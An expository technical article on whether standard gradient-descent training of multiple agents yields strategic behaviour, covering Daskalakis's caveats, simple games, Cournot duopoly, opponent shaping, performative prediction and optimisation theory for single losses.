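# Whether strategic behaviour arises from standard gradient-descent training of multiple agents

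## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several systems learn and each one's results depend on what the others do. Examples include pricing programs in the same market and two copies of a poker program that play each other. Most of machine learning's successes have come in a simpler setting, where one system is trained to reduce one measure of error. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent, which works in that setting, also produces systems that act well among others, for instance by bluffing or returning favours.

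Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on the difficulty of computing equilibria, gave a blunt negative answer in his lectures of 2023. "Strategic Behavior does not emerge from standard training" is the first of five caveats that Daskalakis, in *How to train deep neural nets to be strategic*, attaches to the recent successes of AI. The other four are these:

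- Naively trained models can be manipulated.
- Training that ignores the presence of other agents can have undesirable results, such as collusion.
- Gradient descent, the usual method of training, struggles once there are several agents.
- The equilibria that game theory offers as solutions may not exist.

The same sentence comes first in the list on a slide from MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023), a course Daskalakis taught with Gabriele Farina. The slide describes it as "an inherent limitation for the standard Deep Learning paradigm".

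Daskalakis's slides contain no proof of the sentence and no definition of "strategic behavior" or "standard training". With Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis, he does prove a related theorem, that in some two-player games any method that works from values and gradients needs exponentially many of them to find even a weak, local kind of equilibrium. From this he draws a wider conclusion, that it is unclear how to extend the single-agent recipe to many agents. In *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, he puts that conclusion under the heading "Philosophical Corollary (my opinion, debatable)", though he states the first caveat without any such qualification. He had already called the conclusion personal two years earlier, according to notes on a talk, *Equilibrium Computation and the Foundations of Deep Learning* (2021). According to another set of notes, *Is There a Framework for Deep Learning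 in Multi-Agent Settings?* (2022), he wants researchers to put far more work into modelling the setting, choosing the learning model, deciding what counts as a solution and designing the algorithm.

Daskalakis accepts that machines can play strategically. The opening lecture of the MIT course includes the remark that machines now bluff at poker better than humans. In *ALT Highlights*, an interview with Daskalakis and a report of his 2021 keynote, Bhatia and Rashtchian write that the designers of the Go program AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus built game-theoretic understanding into both systems. AlphaGo searches a tree of possible moves, and Libratus uses a procedure that approximates an equilibrium. The claim therefore depends on what counts as "standard" training.

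The claim also depends heavily on what "strategic" means, because an example in the list of caveats seems to contradict the first one. To illustrate collusion, Daskalakis shows pricing algorithms that each adjust only to their own profit but still learn to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercuts them. Most people would call that strategic, so the first caveat is either false as stated or narrower than it appears.

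### Losses, gradients and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which are written together as θ. A loss ℓ(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does with those parameters. A payoff is the same thing with the sign reversed, a number to be raised. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter rises, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps in the opposite direction:

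θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

Here η is the step size. The process stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A local optimum is a point where no small change to the parameters improves the objective.

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability to each available action in each situation the agent can observe. Since the agent draws its actions at random, one play of a game reveals little about how good the policy is. Policy-gradient methods therefore run many plays and shift the policy's parameters to make actions followed by high payoffs more likely. The gradient of the expected payoff equals the average of u · ∇ log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a and u is the payoff that followed. Everything in that average comes from the agent's own experience, and it contains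 no term for how the other agents will change in response.

### Two small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins a penny if the faces agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Each cell of the payoff table gives the matcher's payoff first.

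| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

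Matching pennies has no such equilibrium in fixed actions, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other face. It does have one in mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2, where neither player can gain by changing their own probability.

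The MIT lectures define the value v(x) of a strategy x in a two-player zero-sum game as the expected payoff x earns against an opponent who knows x and plays the best response to it. A maxmin strategy is one with the highest v, and if both players use maxmin strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of x is the amount by which v(x) falls short of that highest value. In matching pennies, the highest value is 0, which the matcher gets by showing heads and tails with equal probability. A matcher who shows heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|. For example, a matcher who shows heads 70% of the time loses an average of 0.4 of a penny per round to an opponent who always shows tails.

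Exploitability measures only a strategy's safety and leaves out how much it earns from weak opponents. The same lecture acknowledges that a maxmin strategy might not be the most natural choice against them.

The second game is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects each choose whether to deny the crime (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). In MIT's version, each suspect's payoff is the negative of their years in jail.

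| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **One defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The payoffs no longer sum to a constant, so both players can do better or worse together. Such games are called general-sum games. If a player cooperates with probability p and the other player cooperates with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is 2q − p − 2. Cooperating adds one year to a player's own sentence, and the other player's cooperation takes two years off it. Defecting is therefore the best response whatever the other player does. Both players defect and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had cooperated. A game with this structure is called a social dilemma.

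A player can find the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma without considering the other player, which MIT describes as requiring no "counterspeculation". A gradient learner also finds it, because the derivative of its payoff with respect to p is −1 everywhere, so every step lowers p until it reaches zero. Equilibrium play in this game is therefore poor evidence of strategic ability. Matching pennies is a better test because the right strategy must guard against an opponent's reply.

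### Two cases of standard training

From here on, standard training means each agent follows the gradient of its own loss or expected payoff and treats the other agents' parameters as constants. Two quite different procedures fit this description.

In one of them, developers train a single model on fixed data and then release it among other agents. The data contains some evidence of those agents' past behaviour, but they cannot react to the model until training is over. *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024), a tutorial on this problem, gives the everyday examples of models that decide whom to hire, admit or approve, where people can change their behaviour in response. Daskalakis (2023) warns in *AI*, a lecture for a general audience, that the training examples "will most probably fail to capture how other agents will interact with our model".

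Matching pennies shows how severe the failure can be. Suppose a developer trains a matcher on the record of an opponent who showed heads 60% of the time. If the matcher shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 0.2 × (2p − 1) pennies per round. This rises with p, so the matcher learns to always show heads. No strategy does better against the recorded opponent, and the matcher earns 0.2 of a penny per round. But an opponent who notices the pattern can always show tails, and the matcher then loses a penny every round, the worst result the game allows.

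In the other procedure several agents learn at the same time, each on its own gradient. With two agents the updates are

θ₁ ← θ₁ − η ∇₁ ℓ₁(θ₁, θ₂)

θ₂ ← θ₂ − η ∇₂ ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₁ means the gradient with respect to θ₁ alone and ∇₂ the gradient with respect to θ₂ alone. The two gradients taken together form the simultaneous gradient. Agents that learn like this go by the name of naive or independent learners, and Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) treat a broad family of such methods under the heading of competitive gradient-based learning. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, is a variant.

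Both procedures treat the other agents' parameters as constants, but when every agent is learning, those parameters stay constant for only one step. A matcher that has drifted towards always showing heads will soon meet a mismatcher that has drifted towards tails, and the matcher's next gradients will push it back. Neither agent foresees anything; each has its earlier mistake corrected by the other's adjustment. The definition alone does not determine how far a long run of such corrections can go.

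Daskalakis moves between the two cases. One slide for his first caveat shows ChatGPT, a chatbot trained mainly on a fixed body of text. The pricing algorithms belong to the other case, since each learns while its rival learns. But in some versions of the lecture he lists the pricing algorithms under "agents that were trained in isolation", a description that better fits a model trained on fixed data.

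### What "strategic" can mean

Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, defines strategic behaviour by the reasoning behind it. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategic player as one who reasons about how others will act and best responds to those beliefs. A non-strategic or "level-0" player does not respond to explicit beliefs about others. This definition is awkward to apply to a neural network, because the same action can come from either process. For example, a policy that defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma may or may not contain a model of the other player.

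Definitions by conduct are easier to test, and the dispute over standard training involves several that come apart.

An agent is **hard to exploit**, or has low exploitability, if an opponent who knows its strategy gains little from knowing it. Bluffing in poker and randomising in matching pennies both reduce exploitability.

An agent is **reciprocal** if it is more likely to cooperate after the other agent has cooperated than after the other has defected. This requires repeated rounds and some memory of them. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma there is no earlier move to reward or punish, so no training method could produce reciprocity there. Collusion is reciprocity that harms outsiders, as when firms avoid a price war at their customers' expense.

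Behaviour is **aimed at another agent's learning** when an agent chooses it for its effect on what the other agent will learn. The agent may accept a lower reward now to earn more later, once the other has learned the behaviour it wants. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

An agent can have one of these properties and lack the others. In repeated matching pennies, a player that tosses a fair coin every round has zero exploitability. It is not reciprocal, because it ignores what the opponent did in earlier rounds. It also does not influence what the opponent learns, because every strategy earns the same on average against it, which leaves a gradient-based learner with a gradient of zero.

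A matcher facing such a learner could show heads for a hundred rounds, until the learner has settled on tails, then switch to tails and win a penny a round until the learner catches up. Whether the plan is profitable depends on how quickly the learner adapts, but it is clearly aimed at the opponent's learning. An opponent who anticipates the plan can easily exploit it.

Evidence for strategic behaviour therefore has to specify which meaning of the term it supports. An experiment in which independent learners approach a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is evidence about how exploitable they are, but not about whether they reciprocate.

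### The argument, reconstructed

Daskalakis does not give the steps that lead to his first caveat. The steps below are a reconstruction from the lectures and the report by Bhatia and Rashtchian.

1. Standard training holds the other agents fixed: each agent computes its update as though the others' behaviour will stay as it is.
2. With one loss, gradient descent makes progress, and the local optima that it reaches are good enough.
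3. With several losses, neither part of premise 2 holds. Descent may make no progress, and the points at which it would stop may be poor or may not exist.
4. So we should not expect strategic behaviour from standard training.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of standard training. Its force comes from the idea that opens Bhatia and Rashtchian's report, that an agent among other agents has to consider their incentives and anticipate their actions when choosing its own. But premise 1 describes the update, and strategic behaviour is a property of the policy that many updates produce. Even if the update rule does not look ahead, the policy can seem to, because it can learn to react to an opponent's moves within a game, and even punish some of them, if doing so raises its reward during training.

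The second premise is partly a theorem and partly an observation, as Daskalakis says. The theorem is that gradient descent efficiently computes local minima even when the loss is not convex, meaning not shaped like a simple bowl. The observation, or "empirical finding", is that these minima are good enough.

Premise 3 requires a counterpart of the local optimum for several losses. Another edition of the MIT lectures describes an equilibrium as the multi-agent generalisation of a local optimum. *Equilibrium Computation, Deep Learning, and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, 2022) says that gradient methods "commonly fail to find equilibria". *The Invisible Hand of Stability* (So, 2026) recounts as background a consistent impossibility result, published by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2003. It concerns uncoupled learning rules, under which no player uses the other players'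 payoffs in its own updates. Independent gradient learners satisfy this condition. The result identifies a family of games, each with exactly one Nash equilibrium, and shows that every uncoupled rule fails to converge stably to the equilibrium in at least one of them.

"At least one" is a weak quantifier, and results in practice can be far better. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Deep Learning to Play Games*, trained two neural networks against each other on randomly generated games. At each iteration, both networks received a new game and each output a mixed strategy for its side. Stochastic gradient descent then updated each network separately to lower its expected regret, the gap between what its strategy earned and what a best response to the opponent's strategy would have earned. This is standard training by the definition above. The networks ended up playing close to a Nash equilibrium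 in almost all games.

This setting makes learning easier because the payoff tables are small, the networks take them as input, and the loss directly measures distance from a best response. An agent that learns a long game from its own noisy payoffs has much less information. The result still rules out the universal reading of premise 3. It does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which leaves open how common the bad games are.

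The step from the premises to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Worst-case theorems show that an outcome is not guaranteed, but it may still be common. The conclusion here is therefore that we "should not expect" strategic behaviour, rather than Daskalakis's claim that it "does not emerge". One clear case would refute his universal claim. The weaker claim can survive isolated exceptions, but it fails if ordinary training runs often produce strategic behaviour.

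Which premise matters also depends on the kind of strategic behaviour. In matching pennies, the worry is premise 3, because two gradient learners may never settle at the even odds that would protect them from exploitation. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, gradient descent takes both agents straight to the only equilibrium, mutual defection, where they are worse off than if both had kept cooperating. A better optimiser would only get them there sooner. If standard training also fails to produce reciprocity when the dilemma repeats, the reason may well be premise 1, that each agent treats the other as a constant.

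## What a single fixed loss assumes about other agents

Premise 1, that standard training holds the other agents fixed, is true by definition. How much this assumption leaves out depends on whether the other agents appear only in a record of past behaviour, are unchanging programs that the learner plays against, or are learning at the same time.

These cases are easy to compare in a Cournot duopoly, a market where two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Firm 1 produces q₁ and firm 2 produces q₂. The price is 12 minus the total quantity and production costs nothing, so firm 1 earns q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂). Its best response to firm 2's output is (12 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's best response to firm 1's output is (12 − q₁)/2.

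### Learning from a record

Suppose firm 1 trains on data from a period when firm 2 always produced 2 units. With firm 2's output fixed at 2, firm 1's profit from producing q₁ units is q₁ × (10 − q₁). This is a single fixed objective that peaks at an output of 5, with a predicted profit of 25, so firm 1 produces 5. Firm 2 then maximises its own profit by raising its output to 3.5, which lowers the price from 5 to 3.5, and firm 1 earns only 17.5.

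The record is accurate, but it covers only how firm 2 behaved before firm 1 changed its output, so more data from the same period would not have helped.

The same mistake can make cooperative agents fail. In offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents train on a fixed log of earlier play, and each typically learns the best response to its teammates' logged actions. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) calls this "Best Response Under Data" and illustrates it with two agents whose actions are numbers. Each agent's best response is to match the sign of the other's action. In the log, agent x acted positively and agent y negatively, so training pushes x towards negative actions and y towards positive ones. They swap signs and still fail to match. The poor reward would reveal the error in live play, but not in training on a fixed log, because, as *CODA* (2026) points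 out, the agents' current policies have no influence on the data they learn from.

### Playing against fixed opponents

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by interacting with its opponents. If their policies never change, it can correctly treat them as part of its environment. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains why. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single agent's problem, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state and reward. Opponents with fixed policies only add randomness to these outcomes. Averaging over their possible moves leaves a single-agent problem whose optimal policy is a best response to those opponents.

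The result also covers opponents that remember and react, as long as their rules for reacting stay the same. Their memory becomes part of the state, and an agent that cannot observe it has to infer what it can from the history of play.

So if firm 2 really does produce 2 units for ever, an output of 5 is correct and firm 1 really earns 25.

### Learning while others learn

Now both firms adjust their outputs at the same time, each following the gradient of its own profit. Firm 1's gradient is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, and firm 2's is 12 − 2q₂ − q₁. They start at outputs of 5 and 2, with a step size of 0.1. Firm 1's gradient is initially zero, so its output stays at 5, but firm 2's gradient is 3 and its output rises to 2.3. That makes firm 1's gradient negative, so firm 1 begins to cut its output. The firms eventually settle at the market's Nash equilibrium, where each produces 4 units and earns a profit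 of 16, at a price of 4.

Firm 1's profit falls from 25 to 16 along the way, although it never steps against its own gradient. In *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) note that in games generally, a player's cost can rise while the player follows the gradient of that cost.

A learning problem is non-stationary when its rules change during learning. For each firm, the rules include the other firm's output, so the problem changes at every step. Garrido-Merchán describes three effects on reinforcement learning: the best policy keeps changing as the other agents learn, stored experience comes from a combination of policies no longer in use, and the agent's estimates of how good its actions are combine data from opponents at different stages of training, so they may be right for none of them.

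The drift does no lasting harm in this market, because the firms' outputs eventually stop changing and each firm ends up with correct information about the other's output. Firm 1 could still do better.

### The missing reaction term

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, stress that each agent's loss depends on the parameters of all the agents. If the others react, a change in θᵢ therefore affects agent i's loss directly and also through everyone else:

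full effect of θᵢ on ℓᵢ = ∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∇ⱼℓᵢ · dθⱼ/dθᵢ

The term ∇ᵢℓᵢ is the gradient of agent i's loss with respect to its own parameters. In the sum, ∇ⱼℓᵢ is the effect of agent j's parameters on agent i's loss, and dθⱼ/dθᵢ is agent j's reaction to agent i. Standard training sets every reaction to zero, which leaves only ∇ᵢℓᵢ.

When both firms produce 4, firm 1's own gradient is zero. But each extra unit from firm 2 reduces firm 1's profit at a rate of 4, and firm 2's best response falls by half a unit for every unit firm 1 adds. The reaction term is therefore (−4) × (−1/2) = +2, so firm 1 would gain by expanding. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to play its best response, firm 1's profit is q₁ × (12 − q₁)/2. This profit is highest when firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3, which earns firm 1 a profit of 18.

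When one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, then best-responds, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The general formulas in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) give the same figures for this market, including a profit of 9 for the follower.

| Situation | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the record | 5 | 2 | 25 |
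| After firm 2 responds | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Both follow their own gradients | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Firm 1 counts on the reaction | 6 | 3 | 18 |

A firm that trains once on the old record and then never changes its choice earns more than one that keeps learning, 17.5 against 16. Its forecast was badly wrong, but holding its choice fixed makes it a leader by accident.

The size of the reaction depends on how long the other agent has to adjust. If firm 2 takes a single gradient step of size 0.1, its output falls by only 0.1 for each extra unit from firm 1. After ten steps the drop is about 0.45, and it approaches 0.5 as firm 2 settles. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) uses the implicit function theorem to calculate the reaction of a follower that has fully settled. Here, that means finding how the point where firm 2's gradient is zero shifts as q₁ changes. The calculation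 requires firm 2's payoff function, which firm 1 may not know. Methods for opponent shaping include an estimate of the reaction in the gradient.

An agent can also account for the missing term by waiting for the other agent to react. Suppose both firms produce 4 and firm 1 tries 4.5. If it checks its profit before firm 2 reacts, its profit has fallen from 16 to 15.75, so it returns to 4. If it waits until firm 2 has cut its output to 3.75, its profit has risen to about 16.9, so it keeps expanding. Repeated slow trials bring its output to 6, although it only compares profits and has no model of its rival. Simultaneous gradient learners are like a firm that checks its profit before its rival reacts.

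*Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) tests a leader that commits to its choices for a time while the follower learns. In a market with a price of 50 minus total output and a unit cost of 1, the follower used plain gradient ascent. The leader converged to an output of 24.5 and a profit of about 300, while the follower produced 12.25 and earned about 150. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm would earn about 267.

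Relative speed can therefore decide who leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) gives the example of a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week. The filter has already adapted by the time the spammers count their clicks, so the spammers are in effect the leaders. The paper also describes ride-sharing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then log back on. This works because the algorithm updates frequently.

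### Performative prediction

The same problem arises when people act on a model's predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let D(θ) be the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Their framework has two notions of a good model:

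- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model causes.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself cause.

If firm 1's output is the model and firm 2's response is the data, the stable output is 4 and the optimal output is 6. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. It describes the optimal model as a Stackelberg equilibrium with the model's owner as leader.

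The difference matters even when the population has no goals of its own. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same mathematics fits a simple loan example. In this example, 70% of risky applicants and 30% of safe ones would default if the bank's predictions had no effect. The bank's model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for risky applicants and 0.5 − θ for safe ones. These predictions affect interest rates, which raise the real default rate for risky applicants by 0.2θ and lower it for safe ones by the same amount. The loss is the squared error for each applicant.

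Training on the old data gives θ = 0.2. This model predicts that 70% of risky applicants will default, but when it is used, 74% do. Retraining brings θ to the stable value of 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and 75% default. The optimal value is one third, where the model predicts about 83% and about 77% default. Despite this error, its average loss is lower than at the stable value (0.183 against 0.188), because exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

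Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning from the existing data. The missing term may not be a defect to repair, because here the bank lowers its loss by driving more risky customers into default. Accuracy does not guarantee a good outcome either. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always efficiently achievable, however they influence the data, but also shows that they are often undesirable.

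Retraining on fresh data, the usual remedy for changing conditions, leads towards the stable model. If firm 1 repeatedly chooses the best output for the latest data, its output falls from 5 to 4.25 to 4.06 and approaches 4. Its profit after firm 2 responds falls from 17.5 to 16.5 to 16.1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the model's effect on the data is weak enough. Let ε be the most that the data can move per unit change in the model, β the most that the gradient can move per unit change in the data, and γ the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so convergence is guaranteed if this ratio is below 1. In the market, ε = 1/2, β = 1 and γ = 2, so the ratio is 1/4. This matches the example, where Firm 1's distance from 4 shrinks by three quarters each round.

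Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) construct an example in which retraining jumps forever between the two ends of the allowed range. If small gradient steps settle in this example, they settle at twice the optimal parameter value, where the loss is no lower than at zero. Izzo, Ying and Zou split the full gradient into the part that retraining uses and a part that accounts for the shift in the data, which is the reaction term again.

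A better ordinary learning algorithm does not close this gap. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an online algorithm converges to performative stability, however the data change in response to it, if its regret (the accumulated shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This makes stability easier to guarantee, but a stable model can still be far from optimal.

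*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proves that plain retraining is suboptimal even for simple shifts, and shows that regularisation, an extra term in the loss that depends on the parameters, can correct this. In the market example, adding a bonus of q₁²/4 to firm 1's objective would move the stable output from 4 to 6, because the derivative of the bonus, q₁/2, equals the missing reaction term. Whoever sets the bonus must already know how firm 2 reacts.

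### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels that a classifier mislabels. MIT's slides cite work on such attacks to caution that naively trained models can be manipulated. Ordinary training minimises the average error on inputs that do not depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker studies the classifier before choosing the input. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore counts adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction.

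In this case, unlike in the market, the attacker's gain is the classifier's loss. At the attacker's best attack, a small change in the attack makes no first-order difference to the classifier's loss, so the reaction term disappears (assuming a single best attack that varies smoothly with the classifier). An ordinary gradient is enough as long as the attacks are up to date. Adversarial training relies on this, recomputing the attacks as the classifier changes. The reaction term remains in the market because firm 2 maximises its own profit rather than minimising firm 1's.

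### Reactions and strategy that training does include

Opponents often react during play, and ordinary training can account for this. Suppose firm 2 follows a fixed program that each month chooses the best response to firm 1's output the month before. If firm 1's payoff is its average profit over a very long run of months, its best policy is to produce 6 and earn 18 a month. Firm 2's reactions occur within the episode (the stretch of play over which the objective adds up payoffs), so the ordinary gradient includes their effect.

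Standard training can reward reciprocity for the same reason. In a repeated version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each round leads to another with probability 0.9. Three quarters of the opponents play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and the rest always defect. The best policy is to cooperate in the first round, then keep cooperating with opponents who cooperated and defect against the others. Its expected total payoff is −12.75, compared with −13.1 for the best policy that opens by defecting. Finding this policy doesn't require modelling how any agent learns.

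Strategic behaviour can also come from the data. A model that learns to imitate expert players of matching pennies will show heads about half the time and be hard to exploit, even though its loss is fixed and contains no opponent. The earlier matcher became easy to exploit because it was trained to beat a recorded opponent, so whether a model is trained to imitate or to win matters as much as whether other agents are present. Models trained on human text can likewise pick up strategies that people have worked out.

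But imitation does not train the model to predict how others will adapt to it. If a model copies firms that best-respond to their rivals, a rival can hold its output at 6 and the model will cut its own to 3. A person might notice the tactic and refuse to cut output, but the model can do so only if its training data contain such resistance and it has learned to copy it.

Premise 1 therefore assumes only that other agents' learning does not respond to what this agent does. Standard training can still take other agents into account, because a fixed loss can reward good responses to opponents that react, and fixed data can contain good strategy. But if cooperating today would make an opponent more cooperative after its next round of training, standard training gives the agent no credit for that change unless the episode is long enough to include it.

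## Why a local optimum is usually good enough when there is one loss

Premise 2, that gradient descent makes progress on a single loss and reaches good enough local optima, rests partly on a theorem that holds only under some conditions and partly on an observation. Researchers have proved the observation for a few simple kinds of model, but not for practical neural networks.

### Why the loss keeps falling

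The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current point, so a long step can overshoot. How far a step can safely go depends on the smoothness constant L, the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance moved. If the slope stayed the same, a step of size η would lower the loss by η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The change in slope can undo at most Lη²‖g‖²/2 of that. With η = 1/L, this leaves

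ℓ(θ − g/L) ≤ ℓ(θ) − ‖g‖²/(2L)

This inequality is the descent lemma. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves it in two lines, without assuming the loss is convex.

Suppose L is 10, the loss starts 5 above its lowest possible value, and a point counts as nearly stationary if its gradient has length at most 0.1. Each step taken while the gradient is longer than that lowers the loss by more than 0.1²/(2 × 10) = 0.0005. The loss can fall by at most 5 in total, so there can be at most 5/0.0005 = 10,000 such steps. In general the limit is 2LΔ/ε² steps, where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and its lowest possible value, and ε is the largest gradient length that counts as nearly stationary.

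*The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method with fixed step* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2021) proves a tighter bound, which gives 6,666 steps for these numbers. It also constructs a function on which gradient descent does no better than this bound.

These bounds don't depend on the number of parameters, which matters for networks with millions of them. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that if the loss is known only to be smooth, no method improves on gradient descent by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

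Most training uses noisy gradients, because each step uses only a sample of the data. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) shows that the worst-case number of steps then grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of steps by 16, compared with 4 for exact gradients.

All of this depends on every step lowering the same number. In a game, one agent's step can raise another agent's loss, so there may be no such number.

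### Getting past saddle points

A stationary point need not be a local optimum. It can be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, illustrate this with the function

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

The loss has two minima, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a saddle at (0, 0). Gradient descent reaches the saddle if it starts exactly on the line y = 0. It escapes from any other nearby point, because each step multiplies a small y by about 1 + η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, y takes roughly 70 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, and about twice as many if it starts at one millionth.

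A random starting point has zero probability of lying exactly on that line. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that gradient descent from a random start, with a step size below 1/L, has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, which is a saddle where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that are not isolated points, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) to several other gradient-based methods.

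None of this limits how long gradient descent takes to escape saddle points. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function where plain gradient descent passes a series of saddles, coming closer to each one than to the last. Each escape takes several times as long as the one before, so the total time grows exponentially with the number of saddles.

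Random noise lets gradient descent escape saddle points by pushing the parameters off the line that leads to the saddle. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved that gradient descent with added noise gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps if all the saddles are strict. The noise from sampling data is enough if it varies in every direction. Jin and colleagues later showed that noisy descent avoids strict saddles in almost the same time that plain descent needs to reach a stationary point of any kind.

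MIT's lecture cites this line of work for the theorem behind premise 2. The lecture slightly overstates the guarantee, which holds only when saddle points are strict and requires noise for fast convergence. This makes little difference to the comparison with games, because Bhatia and Rashtchian compare games and single-loss training using a weaker target, a point from which no sufficiently small move gives more than a small improvement. With one loss, gradient methods find such a point in polynomially many steps even without strict saddles or noise.

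### What the value of the loss reveals

A developer can measure the loss at any time and often knows the lowest value it could take. The gap between the two is the most that any further training could reduce the loss. Squared error, for instance, cannot fall below zero, so a model with a squared error of 0.3 can improve by at most 0.3, whether or not it is at a local optimum.

The current loss also limits how much work remains. In the earlier example, once the loss has fallen from 5 above its minimum to 1 above it, at most 2,000 more steps can start from points with a gradient longer than 0.1. MIT's slides give this bound on the distance to the end of the path as part of the intuition for why minimising one loss is easier than solving a game.

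A small gradient alone is weak evidence that a point is close to optimal. Carmon and colleagues point out that a nearly stationary point of an arbitrary smooth function may be far from optimal.

The lowest possible loss is sometimes unknown. A model that predicts the moves of an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time cannot have an average squared error below 0.24, because the opponent's choices are random. A developer who doesn't know this might see an error of 0.25 and think there is much left to gain. But the loss still ranks models correctly. If three training runs end with errors of 0.25, 0.26 and 0.40, the developer can keep the model with the lowest error.

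Ranking runs by their loss works because every run minimises the same loss function. When opponents are learning too, an agent's loss can fall simply because its opponents have got worse.

### Where local optima are provably equivalent

Progress and a certificate would matter little if most runs ended in poor local optima. Some models have no poor local optima. One example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight, x, and then by another, y. If the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1, the loss is (xy − 1)²/2. It has infinitely many minima, all with xy = 1 and therefore zero loss. The only other stationary point is a strict saddle at x = y = 0.

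This is the smallest example of a deep linear network, which passes its input through several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that with squared loss and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of such a network is a global minimum, whatever its depth and width. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends this to any differentiable convex loss, if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input layer or the output layer.

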